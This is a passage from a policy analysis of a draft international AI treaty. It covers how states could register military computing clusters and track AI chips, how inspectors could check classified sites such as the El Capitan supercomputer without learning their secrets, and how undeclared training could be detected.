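Two deadlines would solve this. A government could have 120 days to register every cluster it owns, rents or already knows about, and two years to find the remaining private ones. A defence ministry should know where its own computers are, so it has no good reason to need two years.

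### Military computers that the register would cover

Sales figures are little help in estimating how many chips armed forces hold. Epoch AI's sales table lists chips by designer, model and quarter, but not by customer. Ownership figures do not list military chips separately either. Amazon and Microsoft run isolated cloud regions for American secret and top-secret work, and the chips in them presumably count towards the 71% that the big cloud companies own. Chips that defence ministries and weapons laboratories own directly are in the other 29%.

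Figures by country also combine military and civilian use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself.

Some individual machines are better documented because governments advertise them. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons so that the United States can maintain them without explosive tests. It has about 44,000 MI300A accelerators from the American company AMD. According to Epoch AI, an MI300A has 0.99 times the computing capacity of an H100, so the machine's total capacity is about 43,600 H100-equivalents.

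By the formula above, El Capitan could perform 10²⁴ operations in 11,700 ÷ 43,600 days, or a little over six hours. That assumes it would train AI models as efficiently as a purpose-built cluster, which may be generous for a computer designed for physics. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would need less than three days.

El Capitan would therefore be among the first entries on the register, although it was built for physics simulation. Exempting it for that reason would make the treaty's coverage depend on purpose again. The draft's advice to keep AI chips apart from other hardware could not be followed for El Capitan, because each of its MI300A chips combines an accelerator and ordinary processor cores in one package. Under the draft, states need only "aim to avoid" mixing the two, so this does not have to be an obstacle.

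Registering El Capitan would not show that its operators had obeyed the limit, so the agency would also have to monitor what the chips do. A prohibited run would take six hours, less than a tenth of one percent of a year. If the laboratory's records did not account for 1% of the machine's time, those 88 hours would be enough for 13 such runs.

China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, built the Tianhe series of supercomputers. After the United States blocked exports of Intel accelerators for Tianhe-2 in 2015, the university designed its own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so its totals leave out such accelerators. An agency that started with commercial sales data would miss them too.

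### How much a small accounting error could hide

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Roughly 16 million were running, if installation takes about three months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a total of 17.1 million. The number sold is the better starting point for a register, because someone can install a chip sitting in a warehouse.

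If 1% of 20 million H100-equivalents were missing, those 200,000 could perform 10²⁷ operations in 58 days under the assumptions in the table. That is twice as many operations as xAI used to train Grok 4. In 16-bit precision at 40% utilisation, the same number of operations would take nearly five months.

These figures are probably out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If that rate held throughout 2026, the stock would reach about 50 million by the end of the year. One percent of that would be half a million, enough for 10²⁷ operations in 23 days.

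Hiding 200,000 H100-equivalents in one building would be difficult. Epoch AI lists xAI's Colossus 1 as the largest AI data centre in the world in February 2025, when it had about that many. At 700 watts each, 200,000 H100s draw 140 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. Missing chips are more likely to be spread over many smaller sites, where a single run of 10²⁷ operations would require training distributed across sites. But any site with 1,000 of the chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

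How accurate a chip register must be depends on the training limit. Under the MIRI draft, 2,000 missing H100-equivalents, or one in ten thousand, could exceed the limit in six days. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the same chips would take 19 months to exceed it.

The United States and China would also have different worries. If Epoch AI's shares apply to the 20 million total, the United States has about 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. A loss of 200,000 would be 1.4% of the American stock but 10% of the Chinese one. China would have good reason to insist on careful American bookkeeping, because a small percentage error in the American count could conceal a large project.

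For the United States, smuggling may be the greater concern. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Outside evidence on this trade is poor. Epoch AI bases its tally of resold chips on journalists' interviews, sightings of contracts and photographs, and warns that it may have counted some chips twice, once when they left legal channels and again when someone resold them.

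Public sales estimates are far too imprecise to reveal a one-percent gap. Epoch AI says that most of its ranges span about a factor of two, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Errors in separate estimates partly cancel out in the total, but not enough. The agency would need serial numbers from the manufacturers, which it could use to keep an account:

Missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed under supervision − chips on the register − chips in permitted small holdings

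The last term is a serious weakness because the MIRI draft does not require these small holdings to be registered and calls only for "reasonable efforts" by states to monitor sales. A government that could not account for 200,000 chips could claim they were in 12,500 lawful holdings of 16. Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain after states catalogue the larger clusters. That is plausible for private citizens, few of whom can afford even one H100, but an army could own thousands of small sets.

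The treaty could count each owner's chips across all sites. Any owner with more than, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to list every chip, including those in small sets that would not have to be moved. The rule would apply equally to a bank and an air force. Large organisations generally keep inventories already.

### Tracking chips that have not yet been made

Counting chips is easiest at the factory, before any reach a military site. Article VI of the MIRI draft would have the agency monitor production from fabrication through packaging and assembly, and follow each new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared facility. A plant the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap annual production to keep states from stockpiling chips for use after leaving the agreement.

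An agency tracking AI chip production would have few companies to monitor. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. According to Belfield, each controlled item in nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Barnett considers new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

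Inspectors can monitor what leaves a factory without seeing what goes on inside. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they did this for thirteen years at the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them. AI chips are harder to recognise from the outside than missiles, so inspectors would need to see more of the production process. But they could count the chips before a defence ministry took delivery, and later compare the total with the register.

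If capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year, chips made before the agreement would account for 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. Scher and colleagues argue that it would still be necessary to search for old chips, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. A hidden cluster of 10,000 can carry out a prohibited run in 1.2 days, however many monitored chips there are elsewhere. Most chips last only a few years, so the problem would shrink, but better algorithms would let the surviving chips do more in the meantime.

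Factories that serve only their own country's armed forces would be the hardest to include. Article VI covers any plant that is or might be making AI chips, so it applies to them, but foreigners would have to enter yet another set of secret sites. China's commercial production is already difficult to measure from outside. Epoch AI tells readers not to take its ranges for Huawei's output too literally, because it has no revenue model to base them on.

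### The register as a list of targets

Military planners could object that a register would show an enemy where to strike. Computers that analyse intelligence or plan supply would be valuable targets in a war, and consolidation would put more of them in fewer places.

This danger remains under the MIRI draft, which leaves the chips vulnerable by design. Scher and colleagues say that consolidated chips are easier to watch and disable, and that a credible threat to disable them helps deter a state from racing to build superintelligence. A general could reasonably object that the chips would be just as vulnerable in a war unrelated to superintelligence.

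The register would add little to what rivals know about large sites. El Capitan's address is public, and clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate clusters of around 10,000. They are less confident about clusters of 1,000, and they expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Most of what an enemy learned from the register would therefore concern small military clusters.

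States have exchanged similar information before. Under START I, the 1991 nuclear arms reduction treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union made a classified agreement to share coordinates and site diagrams for their declared strategic arms with each other but not with the public or other states. They did this even though the other side would have wanted to destroy those weapons in a war.

This is a good precedent for keeping a military register secret, but it does not fully answer the objection. Each country could already see the other's missile silos by satellite, and each had submarines at sea that the other could not easily find, so neither could disarm the other just by knowing the coordinates. But a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would leave no hidden reserve of comparable importance. States would be more willing to accept the register if they could manage without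 these computers for a while during a war.

START I was also an exchange between two equals, whereas the MIRI draft sends every state's register to an agency that the United States and China control, so India or France would be exposing its military sites to both. Article V does not specify who may see the register, which is a serious omission. One remedy would be to put military locations in a separate annex that only named technical staff could read, and give other governments only each country's total. The United States and China could exchange their annexes directly, as the parties to START I did.

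A state could instead make a sealed declaration. At the start, it would give the agency a digital fingerprint of each entry in its list of sites, a short code from which nobody could feasibly work out the address. When inspectors asked about a site, the state would reveal that site's entry, and they could check it against the fingerprints the state had already submitted. If it matched none of them, the site was undeclared. This could keep the locations of small military clusters secret for the first few months, but not for longer, because the agency cannot monitor a building continuously without knowing where it is.

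Consolidation is also a problem for classified work. Scher and colleagues do not think it would be very burdensome for the owner of a small cluster to move it to a larger data centre and use it remotely, since cloud customers already work that way. But intelligence agencies keep some networks physically separate from all others, and would not want to connect them to a building that foreign inspectors visit. Article V would let an intelligence agency gather its small clusters at its own declared site. This would protect the network better, but it would also create a more attractive target.

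### Chips that move with an army

Article V works best for computers that stay in one building. Armed forces also put computers in vehicles, ships and temporary headquarters, and several of the rules are poorly suited to those.

The 14-day notice applies to "any planned transfer of AI chips", with no minimum number. Read literally, this would require an army to get foreign approval before sending one drone with an AI chip to another base, even though the same article lets small stocks remain unmonitored. Limiting the rule to transfers of chips from covered clusters and transfers that would create such a cluster would avoid this.

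A vehicle carrying a server with eight H100s is below the threshold. Three such vehicles exceed it when they are parked together, because they hold 24 chips at the same site, and they can exceed it even when far apart if their chips work together over a network. A battlefield network that shared work among hundreds of vehicles might count as one covered cluster, which would have to be in a declared facility. Slow radio links would make large-scale training on such a network very difficult, so the treaty could exclude mobile equipment with connections below a stated speed. The agency would need to review that exclusion as distributed training improved.

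The emergency procedure is too loose because it lets a state move chips for "safety or security reasons" and notify the agency as soon as practicable, without a fixed deadline. An army could justify many movements on those grounds. If 1,000 H100-equivalents went missing for 12 days, a state could use them to complete a prohibited training run. The deadline for notifying the agency should therefore depend on the number of chips moved. A two-day deadline for 1,000 chips would leave time for only about a sixth of such a run.

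Armed forces also lose equipment. Article V keeps a broken chip on the register until the agency certifies its destruction, but nobody can supervise the destruction of a server that sinks with a ship. Accepting the navy's word would let a state hide chips by reporting them lost, while rejecting it would leave chips on the register that no longer existed. The agency could ask for wreckage or other evidence where possible, and otherwise keep a separate total of unproven losses. Once that total was large enough for a prohibited training run, the state would have to give up the same capacity elsewhere.

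Some states might ask for a fixed allowance of mobile chips that inspectors never visit. Whether this is safe depends largely on the treaty's training limit. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, a state could reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. A treaty with a high limit could grant the allowance at little risk, but the MIRI draft's limit is too low for that.

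### States that leave a site off the register

A government might agree to the register but omit its most sensitive sites. Barnett warns that states may refuse to include military data centres in any tracking, and that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips before it begins. Even a government that declared all its chips would then struggle to convince its rivals that it had.

Purchase records are the main way to find chips that armed forces have not declared. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Inspectors could check samples of sales against the register, so they would not need the complete records.

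The argument is convincing for very large purchases. Epoch AI estimates that AMD shipped about 57,500 MI300As in the first nine months of 2024. El Capitan's 44,000 equal about three-quarters of that number, so anyone with access to AMD's accounts would notice an order of that size. A secret programme that bought 500 H100s would be much harder to notice, because NVIDIA sold about 650,000 H100s and H200s in the second quarter of 2024 and an intelligence agency could buy through an ordinary company.

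The governments under suspicion would also control the records. The United States could refuse to show China who bought AMD's accelerators, and China could do the same with Huawei's. TSMC's production figures would provide a partial check on American chips because they are held in Taiwan. Smuggled chips may have no formal records, and sales records would not show accelerators that a military university designed for itself. Other states would have to rely on searches for hidden sites to find these chips.

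A state that refuses to disclose where its military chips are might still agree to declare how many it has, for example 5,000 H100-equivalents at unnamed military sites. The agency could include them in its account of all the chips made, and rivals could check the official figure against purchase records and their own intelligence. But 5,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10²⁴ operations in just over two days, so under the MIRI draft, this could only be a temporary measure. Under a treaty that required states to declare only runs above 10²⁶ operations, the same chips would take almost eight months to reach the threshold, so declaring only the number of chips might be enough for several years.

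Governments could begin with less than a full register. In Appendix C, Scher and colleagues describe an early stage in which the United States and China would make confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres. The two countries could start with sites that each can already see from space, and learn how the other protects the information before deciding whether to add smaller military sites.

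## Checking a classified site without learning its secrets

The agency can learn the size of a military computer from a register, but it has to measure or inspect the computer to find out what it does, and its inspectors may come from the owner's main rival. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal check as one that shows a state is following the rules while both sides keep their most important secrets. It warns that a method suitable for road-traffic figures may be impractical for state secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools can make AI rules credible without exposing secrets. Whether a check can protect secrets depends largely on what the site has to prove.

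### What the MIRI draft asks of a military site

Article VII of the MIRI draft requires continuous checks at every declared site to confirm that the chips are not doing anything prohibited. A weapons laboratory that only runs physics simulations therefore has to show that it is not training any large models.

Article IV(2) adds requirements for permitted training runs above 10²² FLOP. It requires on-site approval by both American and Chinese inspectors, supervised access to all the training data and, on request, copies of the model, including the finished version.

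To protect secrets, the fifth paragraph of Article VII allows sensitive sites to have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues say this "helps strike a balance" for reluctant armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Article IV(2) has no such provision. It lets the agency's staff read the data on site, forbids inspectors to remove storage devices, and requires access to be logged according to the data's sensitivity. But the staff still see all the data, and the agency can refuse the run if they aren't shown all of it. A Chinese official could therefore block an American intelligence agency's model, and even if the official approved the run, the international agency would share information about it with Beijing.

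Read literally, this means an army can keep its work secret only if it trains nothing above 10²² FLOP. Drafters who want armed forces to be able to use the permitted band would have to extend the allowances in Article VII to Article IV. They could, for example, have copies of a military model kept at the site under a joint seal.

Other proposals also rely on people at the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven use on-site inspectors, four take measurements outside the chips and three re-run declared work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would have inspectors work alongside laboratory staff, handle the hardware and question employees about their work. A company might accept this, as banks and nuclear power plants do, but a weapons laboratory would not. The agency therefore needs methods that work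 with much less access.

### Switching chips off or limiting what they can do

The most certain method is to turn the machine off. Article VII(3) requires chips to be powered down if the agency decides its other methods cannot give enough assurance, and inspectors must keep confirming that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. The method needs no new technology, and an inspector can check that a supply cable carries no power without learning anything about past work. But the owner loses the use of the machine, which is why Barnett treats shutdown as a last resort. It suits a spare cluster, or a new one waiting for better monitoring equipment.

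Article VII(4) lets the agency impose partial limits, such as restricting how fast chips exchange data. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than running a finished model, so chips joined by slow cables can run a model that answers an intelligence analyst's questions but cannot easily train a large model together. An inspector would look at the cables and switches, which reveal the machine's layout but none of its data. The equipment for this already exists, but the check would give less confidence as distributed training improves.

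A machine that simulates explosions needs fast links between its chips, for much the same reason as one that trains AI. Thousands of chips each calculate one part of the simulated object and must exchange results at every step.

The agency can also restrict arithmetic precision, which Article VII(4) lists as a way to separate AI from other work. Physics codes generally need 64-bit numbers, while training commonly uses 16-bit or 8-bit ones. Chips that could only do 64-bit arithmetic would still run the simulations, and inspectors would learn little from the restriction itself. However, these chips could still train a model, but more slowly. At AMD's published peak speeds, the MI300A chip performs 64-bit operations at best about a sixteenth as fast as 8-bit ones.

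### Measuring power and network traffic

Sensors outside the chips let a machine keep working, but they are only useful if the agency knows which chips they are measuring. The agency therefore first needs cameras on the racks and joint control of whatever enters or leaves the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this kind of portal monitoring as highly feasible within two years. It is also familiar from nuclear inspection, where the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

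During a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, which makes the site's power use rise and fall about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to track this cycle even when its speed drifts. They tested it on artificial power readings for a data centre that was either training a large model or running finished ones. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needed only a meter that took two readings a second.

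They also simulated operators who tried to disguise the pulse. Over a day, the method caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a small training experiment, that disguise required 93% more computation to get an equally good model.

These results show that a cheap meter could make secret training expensive, but they come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has yet repeated them with measurements from a large site. A limitation that matters more for armed forces, which Kimpson and colleagues point out, is that the meter detects a regular rhythm that other kinds of computation can also have. A physics simulation that alternates between calculating and exchanging results is a likely example. The agency could list the rhythms that come from computation other than training at each site, much as astronomers searching for gravitational waves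 keep lists of noise from their instruments, but it would need access to the hardware to compile the list.

A meter for the whole site shows when the machine is busy. From a sudden burst of work at a weapons laboratory, a rival could infer that something had gone wrong with a warhead.

Sensors on individual chips give more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The software learned the current patterns of the chip's permitted work and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

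This is the best experimental result so far for a method that needs no access to a chip's code or data. However, the test covered only one chip and one small model, and the permitted work was either running that model or sitting idle. If 44,000 chips each had such a monitor with the same error rate, they would raise 5,000 false alarms an hour. The agency could ignore alarms from single chips, because a large training run would set off thousands at once, but nobody has tested this approach.

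The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor sounded almost constantly while the chip was idle. That mistake is obvious, but some other faults made the monitor miss training without raising an alarm, so inspectors would have to watch the recording being made. At a classified site, they would then be observing a sample of the secret work, even if only through its electrical current.

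Inspectors can try to account for every operation instead of looking for a pattern. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how they would multiply the power a chip uses by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy, and compare the result with the work the owner has declared. The number of operations per unit of energy changes with the type of work, the temperature and the age of the chip, so a power reading may fit several explanations, such as one amount of training or a different amount of ordinary use. Sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and other computers, are even harder to check.

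The same study concludes that outside sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. It considers violations that would occupy thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months in 16-bit precision at 40% utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, sixteen times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. Methods designed for violations of that size may not be precise enough to enforce the draft's ban.

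Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips. The sample could show that the chips were doing what their owner had declared, but it would contain pieces of the secret work. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips. Simpler devices could measure only the amount and timing of the traffic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests adding such devices to existing machines, along with tamper-detecting power meters, but notes that they can't confirm anything about the computation inside the chips.

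### Re-running work and relying on the chips

To check that a declaration is true, inspectors can repeat part of the work. The owner hands over the code, the data and some intermediate results, and a separate computer re-runs a few randomly chosen segments to check whether the results roughly match. This can provide strong evidence about a declared training run, but it does not detect undeclared work, so the agency still has to account for the rest of the machine's time.

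The difficulty is finding a computer that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and operates the chips so that it can believe the answers. To protect its secrets, the owner controls the outer room, checks everyone who leaves and limits how much information goes out. The owner may also enclose the cluster in metal to block radio signals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests a larger version, a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together.

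A defence ministry might use a trusted cluster for a logistics model. A nuclear weapons laboratory would be much less willing to, because it would have to load its design codes onto chips that a rival had supplied. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a further obstacle if the agency employed citizens of states without nuclear weapons, since the nuclear powers have promised not to help such states make them.

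Engineers have begun to build these systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps and re-running on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to break them. Lucid says the team will publish its failures as well as its successes. Amodo's account, from August 2026, gives no results for either project.

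A chip could also sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a result, and only that certificate would have to leave the site. Some recent chips already have a related feature called confidential computing. Two parties agree on a program, each supplies private inputs, and both see only the output. An agency could use this to test a military model without obtaining a copy of it. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the feature is secure against every state.

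Certificates would in principle reveal the least and prove the most, but they require each government to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the rival that holds the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that the security features of leading chips have a mixed record at best, and that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop features that could withstand attacks by a capable state. The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted gave estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

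Article VII also mentions chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance. The United States and China would both have to agree before the Council used this power, so each could protect its own military computers, but together they could switch off those of France or India. Few armed forces outside the Council are likely to accept that, even if the chips work as intended.

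### Yes-or-no answers from warhead inspection

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same conflict. To confirm that a container holds part of a warhead, they need to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement can reveal the warhead's design. Their solution was an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement, checks it against agreed criteria and shows only whether the container passed.

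From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices to check whether a container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Inspectors would see lights for yes or no, and the raw data would stay inside the device. Britain and Norway later designed a similar device together, partly to learn how a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one could both trust the same equipment. None of this work has yet led to routine inspections of warheads.

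An AI version could put a power meter and its software in a sealed box at a military site. The box would show a red light if it found signs of a large training run and a green light if it didn't. Data on the laboratory's pattern of work would stay inside the box, which would prevent most of the information leak from continuous metering. The question is less clear-cut than in the warhead test, though, because plutonium emits radiation at known energies wherever it is, while the signs of training depend on the machine and its owner's methods.

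The laboratory would worry that the monitoring device contained a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors would worry that it contained a hidden switch that made it always signal compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends simple, open designs that both sides have examined and that every party uses. The laboratory could take apart a random sample of the devices to look for additions, and the inspectors could check the enclosures for signs of tampering. These checks are easier for a power meter than for a device that has to analyze the traffic between chips.

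In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a nuclear warhead is genuine without recording its secret design. The owner loads a set of neutron detectors with hidden starting counts, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. Inspectors would then learn nothing about the design from the matching totals, but a fake would make the totals differ. Researchers demonstrated the idea on ordinary metal objects in 2016.

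That approach needs a reference warhead that everyone accepts as real. Inspectors could get one by choosing at random from missiles on duty, since a state is unlikely to put fakes on them. Kimpson's current probe also needs a reference, but computing has no obvious equivalent of a missile on duty, so inspectors cannot easily know that the work they record is only the declared work. This is perhaps the most important unsolved problem in applying information barriers to computers.

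Managed access is the older and simpler method. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state protect unrelated secrets during certain inspections by covering equipment, removing papers, logging off computers or limiting how many rooms inspectors may choose to inspect. The state must still make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is not evidence of a violation. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers concealed their shape.

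Inspectors at an AI site could count covered racks, check seals and follow power cables without looking at a screen, and states could arrange such visits now. A visit like this can confirm what equipment is present and that the sensors are intact, but not what the chips were doing before the visit. At a chemical plant, inspectors can still examine the chemicals when the computers are logged off to protect secrets. In a data centre, the computation is what they need to inspect, so the same precaution would hide it.

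Staff interviews could fill part of that gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a method in which the owner puts its declaration on a computer and an employee reads it in private. Representatives of both sides supervise the room but cannot see the screen. The employee then tells the inspectors only whether the declaration matches the work, so they learn none of the code. A state can set this up quickly, but it would have to change its secrecy laws so that employees could answer honestly without committing a crime. The method also works less well if only a few loyal people know about a violation.

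### A weapons laboratory's supercomputer

Suppose the United States has to show China that El Capitan, the supercomputer at its nuclear weapons laboratory, is not being used to train a large model. The machine could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold in about six hours, and the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about four minutes. Kimpson and colleagues' method takes five minutes to collect one set of readings, so a four-minute run would end before the set was complete.

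| Option | What China would learn | What would remain in doubt | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | Its location and size | Almost nothing, but the laboratory loses its simulations | Yes |
| Slow the links | The network layout | Whether new methods can train over slow links; simulations would suffer too | Mostly |
| Allow only 64-bit arithmetic | Little beyond the restriction itself | Whether the restriction works; slower training remains possible | No |
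| Meter the site's power | When the laboratory is busy, unless a barrier hides it | Whether a rhythm comes from training or physics | Tested in simulation |
| Put a sensor on each chip | A more detailed pattern of work, unless a barrier hides it | Whether the reference recording is honest | Tested on one chip |
| Tap the network | Samples of weapons data, unless a barrier hides them | Whether the taps see all the traffic | In development |
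| Re-run declared work | Weapons codes, if the trusted cluster leaks | What the machine did in undeclared time | In development |
| Rely on certificates from the chips | In principle, only the answer | Whether American chips tell the truth | No |
| Managed visits and interviews | Layout and some routines | What happened between visits; whether staff lied | Mostly |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers several further options for computers that do non-AI work on AI chips. The laboratory could move its simulations to other kinds of processor, or replace them with neural networks that inspectors could check as AI. Inspectors and the laboratory could also develop a re-running test for the physics code, or identify the type of work from the code or from how data move through the machine. The laboratory could show inspectors any work that isn't sensitive. None of these options suits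 El Capitan well. New processors would require a new machine, a neural network trained on weapons data would be just as secret as the simulation, and most of the other options involve showing the code to somebody.

A combination of methods is more promising. Suppose the chips can do only 64-bit arithmetic, cameras watch the racks, and a power meter behind an information barrier produces one result a day. Training would be sixteen times slower, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a little over four days instead of six hours. If the simulated results held at this site, the meter would easily detect an undisguised run and would detect about seven in eight of the best-disguised ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, the laboratory would have to explain a false alarm about once every three years.

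Those results may well not hold for El Capitan, because Kimpson and colleagues compared training with running finished AI models, and El Capitan runs physics codes. Someone would have to calibrate the meter on the laboratory's real simulations, behind the barrier, while the inspectors satisfied themselves that no training was taking place. China would also need to trust the 64-bit restriction on chips that an American company designed. A future weapons computer could avoid this last problem by using processors with no fast low-precision arithmetic, and inspectors could examine sample processors without seeing any weapons data.

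How often the site answers is another compromise. A light that updates every minute could reveal when the laboratory is responding to an emergency. A monthly answer would hide that, but a prohibited run could finish weeks before anyone knew, and nobody could then prove that the resulting model had been deleted. A daily answer seems reasonable if training takes four days, but too slow if it takes six hours.

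Even this combination fails under the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, because a run of 10²² FLOP would still take only about an hour with 64-bit arithmetic. In the simulations, the meter detected just 44% of the best-disguised runs within that time. A cautious inspector would have to ask for much closer access or order the machine shut down.

Verification would be far easier with a higher threshold. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the whole of El Capitan for 27 days in 8-bit arithmetic, or 14 months in 64-bit. Even if inspectors could not account for 5% of the machine's capacity over a year, the missing operations would total about 7 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold. A rough meter, cameras and occasional visits could therefore be enough at a weapons laboratory if a treaty only required states to declare runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but a ban at 10²⁴ would need closer monitoring, at least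 with the methods available in 2026.

### Whether lighter checks amount to an exemption

Critics of Article VII(5) could argue that it in effect restores a military exemption. If inspectors examine a company's code but see only a pass-or-fail result at an air force base, the air force is less likely to be caught breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues concede that using different methods at different sites could weaken the agreement if states considered them unfair.

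Defenders can reply that the legal duty stays the same. Article VII(5) makes a secret military run a breach however it is discovered, whereas under an exemption the run would be lawful, and a whistleblower or foreign intelligence service that discovered it would have no violation to report. Staff who know that a project is illegal may refuse to work on it, and other states can respond when evidence appears. But the legal duty offers little protection against a run that nobody discovers.

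The answer therefore depends on whether the lighter methods give as much confidence as the ordinary ones. Article VII(5) lets the agency adjust its methods for two reasons, the likelihood that a site will be used for AI and its sensitivity for national security. The first can justify less effort. A site whose chips have slow links needs fewer checks than one that recently trained the world's largest model. Sensitivity is a reason to choose a different method, but it does not make a violation less likely or less dangerous. The draft should treat the two separately:

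> The sensitivity of a facility may affect the means of verification, but shall not reduce the level of assurance required.

"Assurance" would need a numerical definition. The IAEA plans many of its inspections around an amount of material and a detection time, such as eight kilograms of plutonium and one month. An AI agency could require, for example, a 90% chance of detecting a run above the limit within a week, at both military and civilian sites. A sealed meter that met this standard would be as good as a team of inspectors. If no acceptable method met it, Article VII(3) would require the owner to turn the chips off.

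That rule answers much of the objection in principle, but the United States could use its veto on the Executive Council to block an order to switch off El Capitan, and China could do the same for its own laboratories. The two states with the most military computing would then be nearly exempt, while states without a veto, such as India and France, would have to satisfy the inspectors. Drafters could prevent this by denying a Council member a veto over decisions about its own sites. Washington and Beijing would resist that, but each would gain the same protection against the other.

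To avoid close inspection, a government could also move a large commercial project into one of the isolated cloud regions used for secret work. The agency would then have to argue again about whether the work was really military. To discourage such moves, it could limit computing power at any site that wanted fewer visits, by requiring slower links, 64-bit arithmetic or a cap on the number of chips. A weapons laboratory might accept the arithmetic limit because its simulations could continue, but a company training a large model would gain nothing by moving there.

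## Finding undeclared chips and secret training

Monitoring declared sites cannot rule out an undeclared cluster. To keep a military project secret, a government has to conceal a building and its power supply, hide the chips inside, and stop the staff from talking. A rival can look for all three. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect this search to stop working before other verification methods do as limits on training compute get lower, because the other methods deal with chips that the agency already knows about.

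States would do most of the searching themselves. Article X of the MIRI draft relies on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing. It bars parties from interfering with one another's monitoring or using "deliberate concealment measures" against it.

### Buildings, cooling and power

Large data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals and hotels, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. An image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

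The 10,000-chip figure rests on that single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody was trying to hide the data centres Clymer studied. If a state actively conceals its work, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Civilian analysts also have information that they would not get about a military base. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a Meta site in Ohio from land-use maps, gas-turbine permits and pictures of cooling equipment. An air force does not have to publish its permits and can keep foreign aircraft away.

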